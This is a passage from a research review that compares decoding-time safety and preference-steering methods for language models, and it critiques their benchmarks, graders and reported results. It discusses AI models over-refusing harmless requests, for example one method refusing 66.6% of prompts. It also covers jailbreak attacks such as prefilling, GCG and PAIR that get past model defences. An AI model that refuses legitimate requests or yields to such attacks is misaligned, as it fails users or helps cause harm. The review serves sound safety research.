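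Swiss-Knife had the highest balanced score at every weight setting, and all the differences in the average were statistically significant. But its safety score was 0.011 below the unsteered backbone's and tied for the lowest in the table. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that random selection sometimes lets through mildly harmful text where the model should have deflected the request, and suggest excluding candidates above a harm threshold before selection.

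MOD, which did much better in other papers' tests, was the safest method here but refused 66.6% of prompts. Swiss-Knife refused 27.5% and the unsteered backbone refused 29.9%. Swiss-Knife also raised the helpfulness rating from the backbone's 0.669 to 0.810. Karmakar and colleagues report that Swiss-Knife had the lowest refusal rate and the highest helpfulness of all six methods.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from steering, because the drafter writes Swiss-Knife's replies but the table's unsteered model is the backbone. The drafter is Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, so it may write more helpful answers than the backbone even without steering. Because selection is so soft, the drafter alone might score nearly as well, but the comparison does not include it.

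The drafter, backbone and judge are all Qwen models, and Karmakar and colleagues list testing only one backbone family and one judge family as a limitation. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favour models from their own families, but that Llama and Mistral judges do not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge rated Qwen models slightly more harshly than other judges did. Since every method here uses Qwen models, a bias toward the whole family would probably not explain the ranking.

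The judge's helpfulness ratings are a bigger concern. When it scored the outputs of two identical runs on the harmlessness prompts, its harmfulness ratings correlated at 0.984 between the runs, but its helpfulness ratings at only 0.268. Averaging over 840 replies removes much of this random error, but would not remove a consistent bias toward the drafter's style.

### Weights that barely move the result

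Changing the preference weights had little effect on Swiss-Knife's replies, even with normalisation, which is meant to make the weights meaningful. Across the three goals, the rank correlation between the requested weight and the resulting score was 0.21 with normalisation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), and −0.01 without it. A correlation of 1 would mean that more weight always produced a higher score.

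The unsteered backbone ignores the weights, so the variation in its scores is due to chance. The table gives the lowest and highest average score across the seven settings.

| | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered backbone | 0.668–0.717 | 0.968–0.981 | 0.639–0.672 |
| Swiss-Knife | 0.787–0.821 | 0.955–0.973 | 0.649–0.694 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.408–0.716 | 0.910–0.998 | 0.483–0.686 |

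Swiss-Knife's scores varied about as much as those of a model that takes no weights. It scored 0.649 for honesty, its lowest result, when honesty had all the weight, and 0.694 when honesty had none and the other two goals had half each. Swiss-Knife had the most evenly spaced results of the six methods, but Karmakar and colleagues note that this partly reflects how close together the results were.

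They acknowledge that seven settings are too few to rule out a modest effect. But a user moving the weights from one extreme to another would probably notice little change in these three qualities. The soft draw is a likely reason. Even if new weights turn the worst candidate into the best, its chance of selection at that step rises only from about 8% to 23%, and the drafter's preferences weaken the effect further.

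Weights can also have little effect because the goals do not conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models with different weights on pairs of goals. Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness favoured different replies in only 3% of reply pairs, and training improved both goals at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of reply pairs, and the weight produced a clear trade-off between them. A lack of conflict cannot fully explain Swiss-Knife's result, though, because on the same prompts Rewarded Soups' quality score fell from 0.714 with all the weight on helpfulness to 0.408 with all of it on harmlessness.

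Normalised weights can fail during training too. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens, with separately normalised rewards for correctness and length. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard maths test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

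Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct gave better control. Lowering the length weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. At the original weight, the change raised accuracy on the hard test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A decoder could do the same for safety by counting helpfulness only when a candidate is harmless enough, which would make the safety weight act almost like a limit.

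Training on many weightings, as PARM does, is another way to improve control. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, instead change the weights while the model writes. Their decoder keeps a running reward for each goal and computes

new weight ∝ user's weight × exp(−running reward / τ).

If two goals start with equal weights and have running rewards of 2 and 0, then with τ = 2 their weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The goal with the lower reward gets more influence, which can bring the finished reply closer to the balance the user wanted. But the running rewards must also be on a common scale, or a goal can lose weight just because its rewards are measured in larger numbers.

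## What do the benchmarks measure?

With SafeInfer, Llama-2 gave unsafe replies to 2.69% of AdvBench requests. With PARM, Alpaca-7B reached a hypervolume of 113.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. We can't tell from these safety results which method is safer, because researchers mostly test the two kinds of method on different data. They usually test contextual methods on harmful prompts and jailbreaks and report an attack success rate as the main result, often with XSTest as a check for over-refusal. They usually test multi-objective methods on prompts from preference datasets and score the replies with reward models.

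| Method | Base models | Test data | Grader | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInfer | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | AdvBench, HEx-PHI, HarmEval, TechHazardQA and two others | GPT-4, with human checks | Attack success rate |
| SafeDecoding | Vicuna, Llama-2 | Harmful requests under six jailbreaks | Refusal phrases, GPT-4 | Attack success rate, harm score |
| AlignBeam | Five models, 7–8 billion parameters | AdvBench, HarmBench, Sorry-Bench, WildJailbreak | Refusal phrases, judge models | Refusal rate |
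| Test-Time Safety Alignment | Five models, 1–20 billion parameters | WildJailbreak, HarmBench | OpenAI's moderation service | Number of flagged replies |
| Value-filtered decoding | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless replies, helpful replies, similarity to the base model |
| DeAL | MPT-7B | HarmfulQ, HH-RLHF | People | Harmless replies, helpful replies |
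| PARM | Alpaca-7B and 65B, Llama-2-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF | Reward models | Hypervolume, mean inner product |
| RMOD | A small Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Reward models, GPT-4o | Reward for the worst-served goal, win rate |
| Swiss-Knife | Qwen2.5-7B | 120 prompts on three goals | A Qwen judge | Balanced score |

DeAL and CARE are exceptions to this divide. DeAL combines objectives, but its tests include a set of malicious questions. CARE relies on a guard model, but Hu and colleagues tested it on BeaverTails.

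### Collections of harmful prompts

Banerjee and colleagues tested SafeInfer on six sets of prompts. Zou and colleagues' AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions on subjects from profanity to cybercrime. Qi and colleagues' HEx-PHI has 330 in 11 prohibited categories, and Shaikh and colleagues' DangerousQA has about 200 questions written by an early OpenAI model. The other three sets come from the SafeInfer researchers or from groups that include several of them, so people who built the method also helped decide what counts as harmful in half of the test sets. Of these three, TechHazardQA has about 1,850 instructions on seven technical topics, NicheHazardQA has 388 questions on subjects such as propaganda and weapons, and HarmEval has about 550 questions in 11 categories.

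A low attack success rate on these sets shows that a model refuses requests whose harmful purpose is fairly obvious. The purpose is more obvious in HarmEval than in most sets, because HarmEval includes only questions that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity on Perspective, a service that rates offensive language. This filter would tend to exclude a politely worded request for the same information. HarmEval's categories also include tailored financial advice and political campaigning, where a reply can break a company's usage policy without being dangerous.

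HarmBench is a stricter test of misuse. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, the benchmark's builders used GPT-4 to condense AI companies' policies into guidelines, then wrote 400 requests by hand. They removed requests that could plausibly have an innocent purpose and prioritized harms that a search engine would not already make easy.

WildJailbreak is harder because its prompts disguise the harmful request. Its builders had language models rewrite direct requests using two to seven jailbreak tactics collected from real use. The 2,000 harmful test prompts average 142 tokens, compared with 18 for HarmBench. Testing only on AdvBench can make a method look much safer than it is. Averaged over the five models that Chawla and colleagues tested, AlignBeam refused 91.5% of AdvBench requests but only 21.0% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts.

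XSTest measures the opposite failure, over-refusal, but papers don't always use it the same way. It contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, and only the safe ones can reveal over-refusal. Chawla and colleagues list all 450 as harmless, and report that AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 5.6% to 40.0%. If that rate covers the whole set, the model refused 180 prompts, and correct refusals of unsafe prompts could account for much of the increase. Banerjee and colleagues write that they count only "full compliance" as the refusal rate. A higher rate would then be better, but they treat it as worse, so they probably meant full refusal.

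### Preference datasets

Preference datasets contain replies with human judgements, and researchers use them to train scoring models and as a source of test prompts. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 160,000 prompts with replies, many from multi-turn conversations. PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, both from a group at Peking University, focus on safety. Lin and colleagues used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 10,000 items, each labelled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

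Many of the prompts in this kind of data are themselves harmful, so being helpful can mean assisting with harm. One test prompt in the PARM experiments asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The steered model lists ways to do it when all the weight is on helpfulness, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it offers steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught", starting with making sure that every claim is accurate. On a prompt like this, moving along the Pareto frontier from helpfulness to harmlessness mostly means moving from compliance to refusal, and a developer would not want the model at the helpful end.

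Einbinder and colleagues instruct their helpfulness judge to label a reply unhelpful if the user asks how to carjack someone and the model explains how to avoid being carjacked. This keeps helpfulness separate from safety, but it also means that even the best safe answer to such a request counts as unhelpful.

A good frontier on PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't show that a method avoids over-refusal. A model could move smoothly between helping with fraud and refusing to, yet still refuse a harmless request, such as explaining how to blow up a balloon. XSTest would detect this, but the main PARM experiments don't include it. SafeInfer's tests do include XSTest, but they don't measure how well the model follows a user's preferred balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the method has no preference weights.

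### Three ways to count a safe reply

Searching for refusal phrases is the grading method that needs the least computation, but it can change the size of a result considerably. On AdvBench and HarmBench's standard prompts together, phrase matching gave unsteered Llama-3.1-8B a refusal rate of 16.9%. A judge model rated 49.1% of its replies harmless, a higher figure because the replies were often too incoherent or repetitive to be useful. With AlignBeam, the two rates were about 91% and 97%, calculated from Chawla and colleagues' figures. The gain is 74 percentage points by phrase matching and 48 by the judge. Chawla and colleagues call the phrase-matching gain a lower bound on the true one, which is right only if incoherent text counts as a safety failure.

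Judge models can recognise a safe reply that contains no stock refusal, but they also make errors. SafeInfer used GPT-4 to judge whether a text raised "ethical concerns", a broader and vaguer standard than whether it would help someone do harm. In one of the field's more careful checks, Banerjee and colleagues then had four people with experience in AI safety assess a random 40% of the replies. GPT-4's labels matched theirs in more than 93% of cases, and the four agreed closely with one another.

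Even so, 93% agreement is too low to confirm small differences when unsafe replies are rare. The AdvBench rates for Llama-2 are consistent with a sample of 260 prompts, with five unsafe replies for the contrast alone and seven for the full method. At 7% disagreement, about 18 of the 260 replies would be labelled differently. Such errors are far too few to explain the fall from 20% to under 3%, but the ranking of SafeInfer's variants on AdvBench could easily be wrong.

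The third approach uses a continuous score from a reward model or moderation service. OpenAI's moderation service rates the text, not the model's willingness to help, so a refusal that repeats the harmful request can score badly, while a full but harmless answer scores well. The experiments in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* generated only 128 tokens per reply. The paper argues that this is enough because any harmful passage raises the score, but the service cannot rate text that would have come after the cutoff.

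### Learning the grader

A grader's errors distort results more when the same grader, or a similar one, also guides decoding. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it adds three points for a stock disclaimer. One candidate reply deserves a 6 and has no disclaimer. Another deserves a 4 but has one, so it scores 7. A decoder that follows the reward model picks the second reply. If the same reward model then grades that reply, harmlessness appears one point higher than it would have been with the first reply, when it is actually two points lower. The more candidates the decoder compares, the more likely it is to find one with a score inflated in this way.

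ARGS, InferenceGuard and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* all report results from the same scorer that guided the decoder. The link between guidance and evaluation is less direct in value-filtered decoding. Llama-3.1-8B labels the training data for the classifier that steers the model, then judges the steered replies. It is also one of the three models being steered, so in that case it evaluates its own output.

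The safety judge's instructions show what the classifier could pick up. Under them, any reply containing an explicit or partly masked slur is unsafe, even if it mentions the word only to explain why it is offensive. A reply that describes criminals' tactics in usable detail is also unsafe, even when it is meant to help people protect themselves. A filter can therefore raise its score by avoiding such words and subjects. Some developers would want that, but others would consider it a loss of useful information.

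Einbinder and colleagues revised the judge's instructions by hand to improve its agreement with human labels, and reported agreement on 256 of 280 examples, or 91.4%. If those examples also guided the revisions, agreement on new ones would probably be a little lower. On HH-RLHF, a 45% limit on altered safe replies raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 93.5%. That gain of 9.5 points is only slightly larger than the 8.6% of examples on which the judge and people disagreed. The judge's errors would mostly cancel out if they affected steered and unsteered replies equally, but not if the classifier had learned the same errors.

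PARM's scoring is further removed from its training. Lin and colleagues trained it on labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, then scored it with two public reward models from the group that built the dataset. PARM did not train on those models' scores in this experiment, but the models probably learned from similar annotations. If the annotators shared a bias, for example towards longer replies, PARM could score higher without giving better replies. The test that includes humour is more circular. HH-RLHF has no humour labels, so the three reward models that scored the final replies probably also labelled the training data.

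A second, independent judge helps show how much of a gain is real. RMOD's lead over equal weights, for instance, shrank when GPT-4o compared the replies. In AlignBeam, the small model that chooses between candidate replies has no part in scoring the results. DeAL's human ratings are also independent, but human raters are expensive and the tests were small.

### Was HarmEval a fair test of SafeInfer?

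SafeInfer has a different problem, because its method and one of its tests both use data from HarmEval. Banerjee and colleagues took the example refusals from HarmEval, along with about 100 questions for training the harmful model. They do not describe a split that kept these questions out of the test.

The test probably covered all of HarmEval, including the questions used to train the harmful model. HarmEval has about 50 questions in each of its 11 categories, and every category's attack success rate is a multiple of 2%, as it would be in a test on 50 questions. According to the paper, the tests used every question in any category with fewer than 100. The refusal examples may overlap with the test even more, because about 100 prompts, each with ten answered questions and one unanswered question, have room for about 1,100 questions, twice as many as HarmEval contains.

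Overlap could help SafeInfer because the harmful model would give especially high probabilities to harmful answers it had seen in training, and SafeInfer subtracts those probabilities. The jailbreak results fit this explanation. The five attacks succeeded more often against unsteered Llama-2 on HarmEval (46% to 68%) than on AdvBench (29% to 52%). They also succeeded more often against SafeDecoding on HarmEval (9% to 22%) than on AdvBench (5% to 13%). Against SafeInfer, they succeeded less often on HarmEval (0% to 2%) than on AdvBench (0% to 7%).

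However, SafeInfer lowered Mistral's rate on HarmEval only from 35.09% to 29.09%, the smallest reduction on any of the six sets. Any advantage from the overlap wasn't enough to make the method work well there. The other five sets are better evidence for SafeInfer because they don't have this known overlap.

HarmEval also has two baselines for unsteered Llama-2. The attack success rate is 21.63% in the main results and 12.73% in the table for edited models, although the rates for the other five sets are the same in both. On 550 questions, these rates correspond to 119 and 70 unsafe replies. The breakdown by category supports the higher figure. The edited model's rate was 18.18%, so editing made Llama-2 safer on HarmEval if the higher baseline is correct, but less safe if the lower one is.

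Another figure in the same table, Self-CD's attack success rate of 0.18% on AdvBench, can't be right as described, because one unsafe reply in a sample of about 200 questions would already be 0.5%. The baseline methods may have been tested on a different sample, or the figure may be a misprint.

Lin and colleagues separated their training and test data more cleanly, randomly dividing the 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF items into 8,000 for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. This prevents simple reuse of training items in the test, but the test prompts still come from the same source. A good result shows that PARM works on more data of the same kind, but is weaker evidence that it works on requests that look different.

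### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests use attacks that don't depend on how the defence works, such as WildJailbreak's fixed list of prompts. A real attacker might know the method and look for its weak point. SafeDecoding, for example, gave almost no protection when Wang and colleagues supplied the start of the reply. Against a method with a value function, an attacker could search for wording that the classifier wrongly rates as safe. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports that running its own search in reverse failed to make replies more harmful. This result is mildly reassuring about the models, but the experiment didn't attack the defence.

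Long conversations also get little attention. HH-RLHF includes dialogues of several turns, but the earlier turns are already written and the decoder adds only a reply. Such a test can't show what happens when a user tries again after a refusal. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) did test attacks that unfold over several turns, and they were the hardest for its agent to stop.

The same paper tested Qwen3-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The older experiments don't address where the reply begins in such models. A method that steers the first few tokens would steer the start of the reasoning, and the answer might come thousands of tokens later. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* included GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons before it answers, but the test had a limit of 128 tokens, so it may have covered little of the answer.

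None of the set-ups in the table tests an agent that uses tools, and their main test sets are in English. Both gaps affect the graders as well as the methods. A list of English refusal phrases will miss a refusal in Hindi. A moderation score for an agent's words would be the wrong measure, because a command to delete files can do damage without containing any offensive or suspicious text. Images are another gap. In a 2026 survey of decoding methods, Wang and colleagues found far more work on text than on models that also process images.

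The base models are a limitation too. Most have seven or eight billion parameters, although Chawla and colleagues report that AlignBeam also works on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and PARM's tests include Alpaca-65B. Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2 all date from 2023. A method looks effective on a model with weak safety training because there is plenty of room for improvement. When GPT-OSS-20B answered 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts without any steering, the moderation service flagged only 17 replies. On a model like that, a method's effect on ordinary use could matter more than the few harmful replies it prevents.

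Damage to ordinary abilities can also be hard to detect in weak models. AlignBeam lowered MedLlama-3-8B's score on MedQA, a medical exam, from 13.1% to 12.7%, but a model that starts at 13.1% has little ability to lose. The fall from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, a maths test, is more informative. Both tests used a setting that needs less compute, with one candidate reply and no judge, whereas the main safety tests used three candidates and a judge. The main safety gains and the small losses in accuracy therefore come from different versions of the method.

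## Where do the results agree and where do they conflict?

SafeDecoding, MOD and ARGS all appear as baselines in later papers, so researchers other than their inventors have tested them. Those researchers have no reason to make an older method look good, but they probably spend less time tuning it than their own. A baseline's poor result can therefore come from the method itself or from how they re-created it.

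### SafeDecoding and harmless questions

SafeDecoding's protection against jailbreaks holds up across both studies that tested it, with prefilling attacks as the known exception. When Wang and colleagues, who developed SSD, tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna, the GCG, PAIR and DeepInception attacks succeeded on at most 4% of attempts, down from 58% to 86% without a defence. Xu and colleagues had reported at most 9% in the original SafeDecoding paper.

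The studies disagree about how often SafeDecoding refuses harmless questions. Two of them measured refusals of XSTest questions by Llama-2-7B.

| | No steering | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 17.83% | 80.30% |
| Wang and colleagues, judge model | 20.00% | 28.40% |
| Wang and colleagues, refusal phrases | 26.80% | 65.60% |

The figures for the unsteered model are fairly close, so the conflict is about how to count SafeDecoding's refusals. On XSTest's 250 safe questions, the judge labelled 71 replies as refusals and phrase matching labelled 164. So at least 93 replies contained a stock refusal phrase, but the judge did not label them as refusals. Such replies are likely because SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, which lets the model apologise and then answer the question.

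The 80.30% may have a similar explanation. Banerjee and colleagues don't make clear which replies they counted as refusals. If they counted every reply short of full compliance, the figure could include apologies followed by an answer. The percentages also don't fit 250 questions, since each would have to be a multiple of 0.4%. They may have left out some questions or averaged several runs.

The paper's two tests of harmless questions with alarming words give different results. On XSTest, SafeDecoding's refusal rate was four times SafeInfer's 20.09%. On OKTest, both methods scored 0.10, and the unsteered model scored 0.14. The paper doesn't explain whether a higher OKTest score is better, but the two methods tied either way.

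The 80.30% also comes from a single base model. Banerjee and colleagues did not run SafeDecoding on Mistral because they lacked information about its fine-tuning data, and SafeDecoding's results depend heavily on how its expert model was trained.

The judge's 28.40% is the best available estimate of how often SafeDecoding leaves a harmless question unanswered on Llama-2. That is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than if the rate were 80.30%. The needless apologies are also a drawback, because users have to read past them.

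Xu and colleagues found only a slight drop in usefulness on MT-Bench, but the benchmark's ordinary instructions are unlikely to trigger refusals. Wang and colleagues found somewhat larger losses. On 1,000 varied instructions, Llama-2-7B's helpfulness fell from 4.15 to 3.87 out of 5. Vicuna's score on GSM8K maths problems fell from 24.6% to 15.5%, a surprisingly large effect for two steered tokens. Wang and colleagues scored the maths answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, so some of the drop could come from changes in wording.

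### SafeInfer against SafeDecoding and Self-CD

SafeInfer had the lowest attack success rate of the three methods on every set of direct requests. The table shows the results for Llama-2 and omits HarmEval because SafeInfer's examples came from it.

| | DangerousQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | NicheHazardQA | TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.50% | 20.00% | 49.09% | 31.55% | 43.00% |
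| Self-CD | 5.50% | 3.30% | 4.20% | 8.79% | 20% |
| SafeDecoding | 5.00% | 4.92% | 6.36% | 2.77% | 9.10% |
| SafeInfer | 3.00% | 2.69% | 3.64% | 1.94% | 6.14% |

SafeInfer leads SafeDecoding by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points on all five test sets. These differences are within the grader's margin of error on any one set, but their consistent direction is some evidence of a real lead. The AdvBench comparison may not be exact. SafeInfer's rates there fit a sample of 260 requests, but the other two methods' rates, 4.92% and 3.30%, don't correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 260, so those methods may have been tested on different requests.

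SafeInfer's lead was larger on requests disguised as programming tasks, where 16.57% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 27.00% for SafeDecoding and 40.29% for Self-CD. After Banerjee and colleagues edited Llama-2 with ROME, this lead over SafeDecoding shrank to 0.72 percentage points (23.71% for SafeInfer and 24.43% for SafeDecoding). On Mistral, SafeInfer beat Self-CD on all six sets, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

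Self-CD's results are harder to explain. The method suppresses refusals, so it should not have made Llama-2 much safer, yet the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 20% to 3.30%. An implementation that steered towards the safety prompt would explain the drop, but the paper describes the original design, which steers away from it.

The studies disagree more about how safe Llama-2 was without steering. Both tested the 7-billion-parameter chat model, but Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0% on both AdvBench and HEx-PHI, while Banerjee and colleagues measured 20% on AdvBench and 49.09% on HEx-PHI. For PAIR jailbreaks of AdvBench requests, Wang and colleagues measured 4% and Banerjee and colleagues measured 52%.

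Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment supports the lower figures, since Llama-2 opened nearly all its replies to HEx-PHI requests with a refusal. The judges' instructions probably account for much of the gap. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a text raised ethical concerns, and a refusal that discusses the crime at length might raise them. The judge in the SSD study instead rated how harmful the reply was, given the question. People agreed with GPT-4's labels, but if they were answering the same broad question, they might have flagged the same refusals.

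If this is right, some of SafeInfer's apparent gain on Llama-2 comes from making refusals shorter and plainer, and the original model was already refusing most of those requests. This would affect SafeDecoding's and Self-CD's gains in the same table equally, so it matters more for the size of the improvement than for the comparison between methods.

### Why did MOD do so badly in one study?

MOD beat Rewarded Soups in most of Shi and colleagues' own tests, and also in Lin and colleagues' experiments on PARM. But in *Swiss-Knife*, it lost by a wide margin and refused 66.6% of the prompts.

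For these comparisons, Shi and colleagues used Llama-2 and Alpaca as base models, Lin and colleagues used Alpaca, and Karmakar and colleagues used Qwen2.5. Within each study, however, both methods started from the same base model. A different base model could change the size of the gap between the methods, but there is no obvious reason it would change which one does better.

The training of the component models is a more promising explanation. In their best-known experiment, Shi and colleagues tuned the models with reinforcement learning, while Karmakar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. But Lin and colleagues also used DPO and LoRA, and MOD still won, so this kind of training does not by itself make MOD fail.

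A single adapter that refuses too readily might explain the conflict. MOD multiplies the models' probabilities, so a model that is nearly certain of a refusal can outweigh the others. Suppose the harmlessness model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.998 and "Sure" and "It" 0.001 each, while the helpfulness model gives "Sorry" 0.05, "Sure" 0.85 and "It" 0.10. With equal weights, MOD gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.85, while an ordinary average would give it 0.52. The harmlessness adapter in *Swiss-Knife* does seem to refuse readily, judging by the low quality of Rewarded Soups' replies when that adapter had all the weight.

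The paper's results can test this explanation. If the harmlessness adapter caused the refusals, they should disappear when its weight is zero. When all the weight is on one goal, MOD and Rewarded Soups should both reduce to the same adapter, so their scores should match.

| All weight on | MOD, quality | Rewarded Soups, quality | MOD, safety | Rewarded Soups, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.363 | 0.714 | 0.992 | 0.910 |
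| Honesty | 0.326 | 0.700 | 0.991 | 0.940 |
| Harmlessness | 0.349 | 0.408 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The results for MOD and Rewarded Soups roughly match for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, where MOD's quality score is about half that of Rewarded Soups. The gap of 0.351 is too large to be chance, because the unsteered model's quality varied by only 0.049 across seven runs. Both methods used the same sampling settings, so those can't explain the gap either.

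That suggests a problem in the implementation. MOD behaved much like the harmlessness adapter whatever the weights were, which could happen if the code failed to switch adapters. This is a guess, and it may not fully explain the results, because MOD's honesty score was lower than that adapter's. The listed settings also give MOD a β of 0.1. Shi and colleagues' rule for this kind of training has no β at decoding time, so if the code used that value to rescale scores, it was running a different method. Alternatively, the entry may record how the adapters were trained.

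The choice of metric and prompts made the loss look larger but did not create it. The balanced score falls when a model refuses, and two-thirds of the 120 prompts came from helpfulness and honesty test sets, where refusing is usually wrong. Even if MOD refused every harmlessness prompt, it must also have refused about half of the others. A model that refused as often would lose much less on Lin and colleagues' red-teaming prompts, which were written to provoke harmful replies. But the mismatch in the table already appears in the quality scores, before any averaging across goals.

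The *Swiss-Knife* result is therefore weak evidence against MOD. MOD's advantage over Rewarded Soups is reasonably well supported, and Lin and colleagues independently confirmed it. MOD's rank against newer methods is not settled, because GenARM and PARM both had larger hypervolumes than MOD in Lin and colleagues' tests but smaller ones in Chen and colleagues' tests of CAGE.

### ARGS and the cost of following a reward

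Khanov and colleagues reported in 2024 that ARGS earned a higher average reward than greedy search. Three later studies found instead that ARGS makes replies less useful.

Ji and colleagues, who developed InferenceGuard, found that ARGS often kept replies safe but made most of them very short, and that its average reward was much lower than the unsteered model's. Their reward model came from Khanov and colleagues' work, so a stricter scorer probably doesn't explain the reversal. The safety penalty they added to ARGS is a more likely cause, because a reply that stops early has less opportunity to incur it.

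The safety budget that worked well with beam search was found to be ineffective with ARGS, which commits to one token at a time. The budget has no influence until it runs out, and by then ARGS can't go back and choose a different path, whereas beam search still has other partial replies to continue.

In *Swiss-Knife*, ARGS scored below the unsteered model on quality and honesty, and slightly below it on safety. Karmakar and colleagues used a reward weight of 0.1, carried over from adapter training. ARGS might have scored higher with a tuned weight, especially because it is sensitive to how its rewards are scaled.

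Einbinder and colleagues' version, which followed a safety classifier, changed even replies that were already safe and made them less helpful on average.

None of the three studies tested ARGS exactly as published, so they don't refute the original result. But each replaced its reward in a different way and measured usefulness differently, and ARGS lost some usefulness in all three. The original gain is also weak evidence of usefulness, because the same reward model both guided the replies and scored them.

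For generating helpful replies, GenARM is a better-supported alternative anyway, since GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of ARGS in most comparisons.

### Does steering help weak models more?

Steering usually removes more unsafe replies from a model that starts with more of them, but that does not mean it works better on weak models. The table shows the share of unsafe replies before and after steering, with the less safe model of each pair on the left. For InferenceGuard, "unsafe" means over the safety budget.

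| | Less safe model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, 20 prefilled tokens | Vicuna: 68.79% → 10.30% | Llama-2: 34.24% → 5.76% |
| SSD, GCG | Vicuna: 86% → 10% | Llama-2: 20% → 6% |
| SafeInfer, AdvBench | Mistral: 65.00% → 21.54% | Llama-2: 20.00% → 2.69% |
| SafeInfer, TechHazardQA | Mistral: 72.42% → 48.28% | Llama-2: 43.00% → 6.14% |
| InferenceGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | Alpaca: 70.53% → 8.96% | Beaver: 24.11% → 0% |

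The less safe model improved by more percentage points in four of the five rows. But the share of unsafe replies removed was clearly larger for that model only against GCG, which was tested with just 50 requests. With prefilled tokens, for example, Wang and colleagues' method removed 85% of Vicuna's unsafe replies and 83% of Llama-2's.

On TechHazardQA, SafeInfer removed 86% of the unsafe replies from Llama-2, the safer model, but only a third of those from Mistral. ACD, which also adds a prompt that encourages refusal, instead worked better on less safe models.

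InferenceGuard's average helpfulness reward rose by 0.66 on Alpaca and by 4.44 on Beaver, a difference that safety scores alone would not show. Ji and colleagues don't test why, but a likely reason is that Beaver produces many safe candidates at each step, so the search can choose the most helpful of them, whereas on Alpaca it has to look harder to find any acceptable candidate.

Newer models are not always safer. With 20 prefilled tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 49.84% of requests, more than the older Llama-2. SSD reduced that to 5.85%, but also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 81.8% to 75.2%. So a recent, safety-trained model can still benefit a lot from SSD when an attack gets around its training.

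These comparisons can't isolate the effect of safety training, because Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2 differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would be to give copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of safety training, then apply the same steering to each.

### Running costs

Generation speed depends on hardware, software and reply length, so times from different papers are not comparable. The ranking of methods by speed within each study is still informative.

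In *Swiss-Knife*, the unsteered model produced 24.5 tokens a second, MOD 8.08, ARGS 4.05 and Swiss-Knife 2.13. MOD took three times as long as the unsteered model, as one would expect from running three models in turn. At Swiss-Knife's speed, a reply of 512 tokens takes four minutes instead of 21 seconds. Scoring seven candidates with three adapters at each step takes the most time, and with one adapter the speed rose to 4.83 tokens a second. Changing the goals adds very little time by comparison, since swapping an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds.

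Lin and colleagues timed three methods steering Llama-2-7B towards three goals. To generate 512 tokens, PARM took 38.96 seconds, GenARM 48.39, and the variant of MOD with small guiding models 58.98. They describe PARM as faster than GenARM by a factor equal to the number of goals, three here, but the measured factor is 1.24 because both methods spend most of their time running the base model. If the models' running times add up, each small reward model takes about 4.7 seconds and the base model about 34. PARM would then slow generation by about 14%, though Lin and colleagues don't report the unsteered time.

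SSD is unusual because it made generation faster. It took 0.92 times as long per token as the unsteered model on Vicuna, 0.89 times as long on Llama-2-7B and 0.71 times as long on Llama-2-13B. SSD's speculative sampling saves more time when the large model is slower. SafeDecoding took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long on the same models.

But the unsteered models in that comparison did not have a small model drafting tokens for them. A developer who cares about speed could add one without any safety steering, and SSD might well be slower than that. It is fairer to conclude that SSD's safety steering can use the same small model as a speed-up the developer may want anyway. The ratios also leave out the compute used to train TinyLlama.

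### What each method needs

Most of these methods need more access to the base model than a paying customer usually gets from an AI company.

| | Access to the base model | Other models running | Shared vocabulary needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInfer | Hidden state, token probabilities | A harmful copy of the base model | Yes |
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities | A safety-tuned copy | Yes |
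| SSD | Token probabilities | A small safety-tuned model | Yes |
| AlignBeam | Token probabilities | A small anchor and a judge | No |
| Self-CD | Logits from two runs | None | No second model |
| MOD | Logits of each tuned model | One tuned model per goal | Yes |
| GenARM | Token probabilities | One reward model per goal | Yes |
| PARM | Token probabilities | One reward model | Yes |
| ARGS | The top tokens and their scores | A reward model | No |
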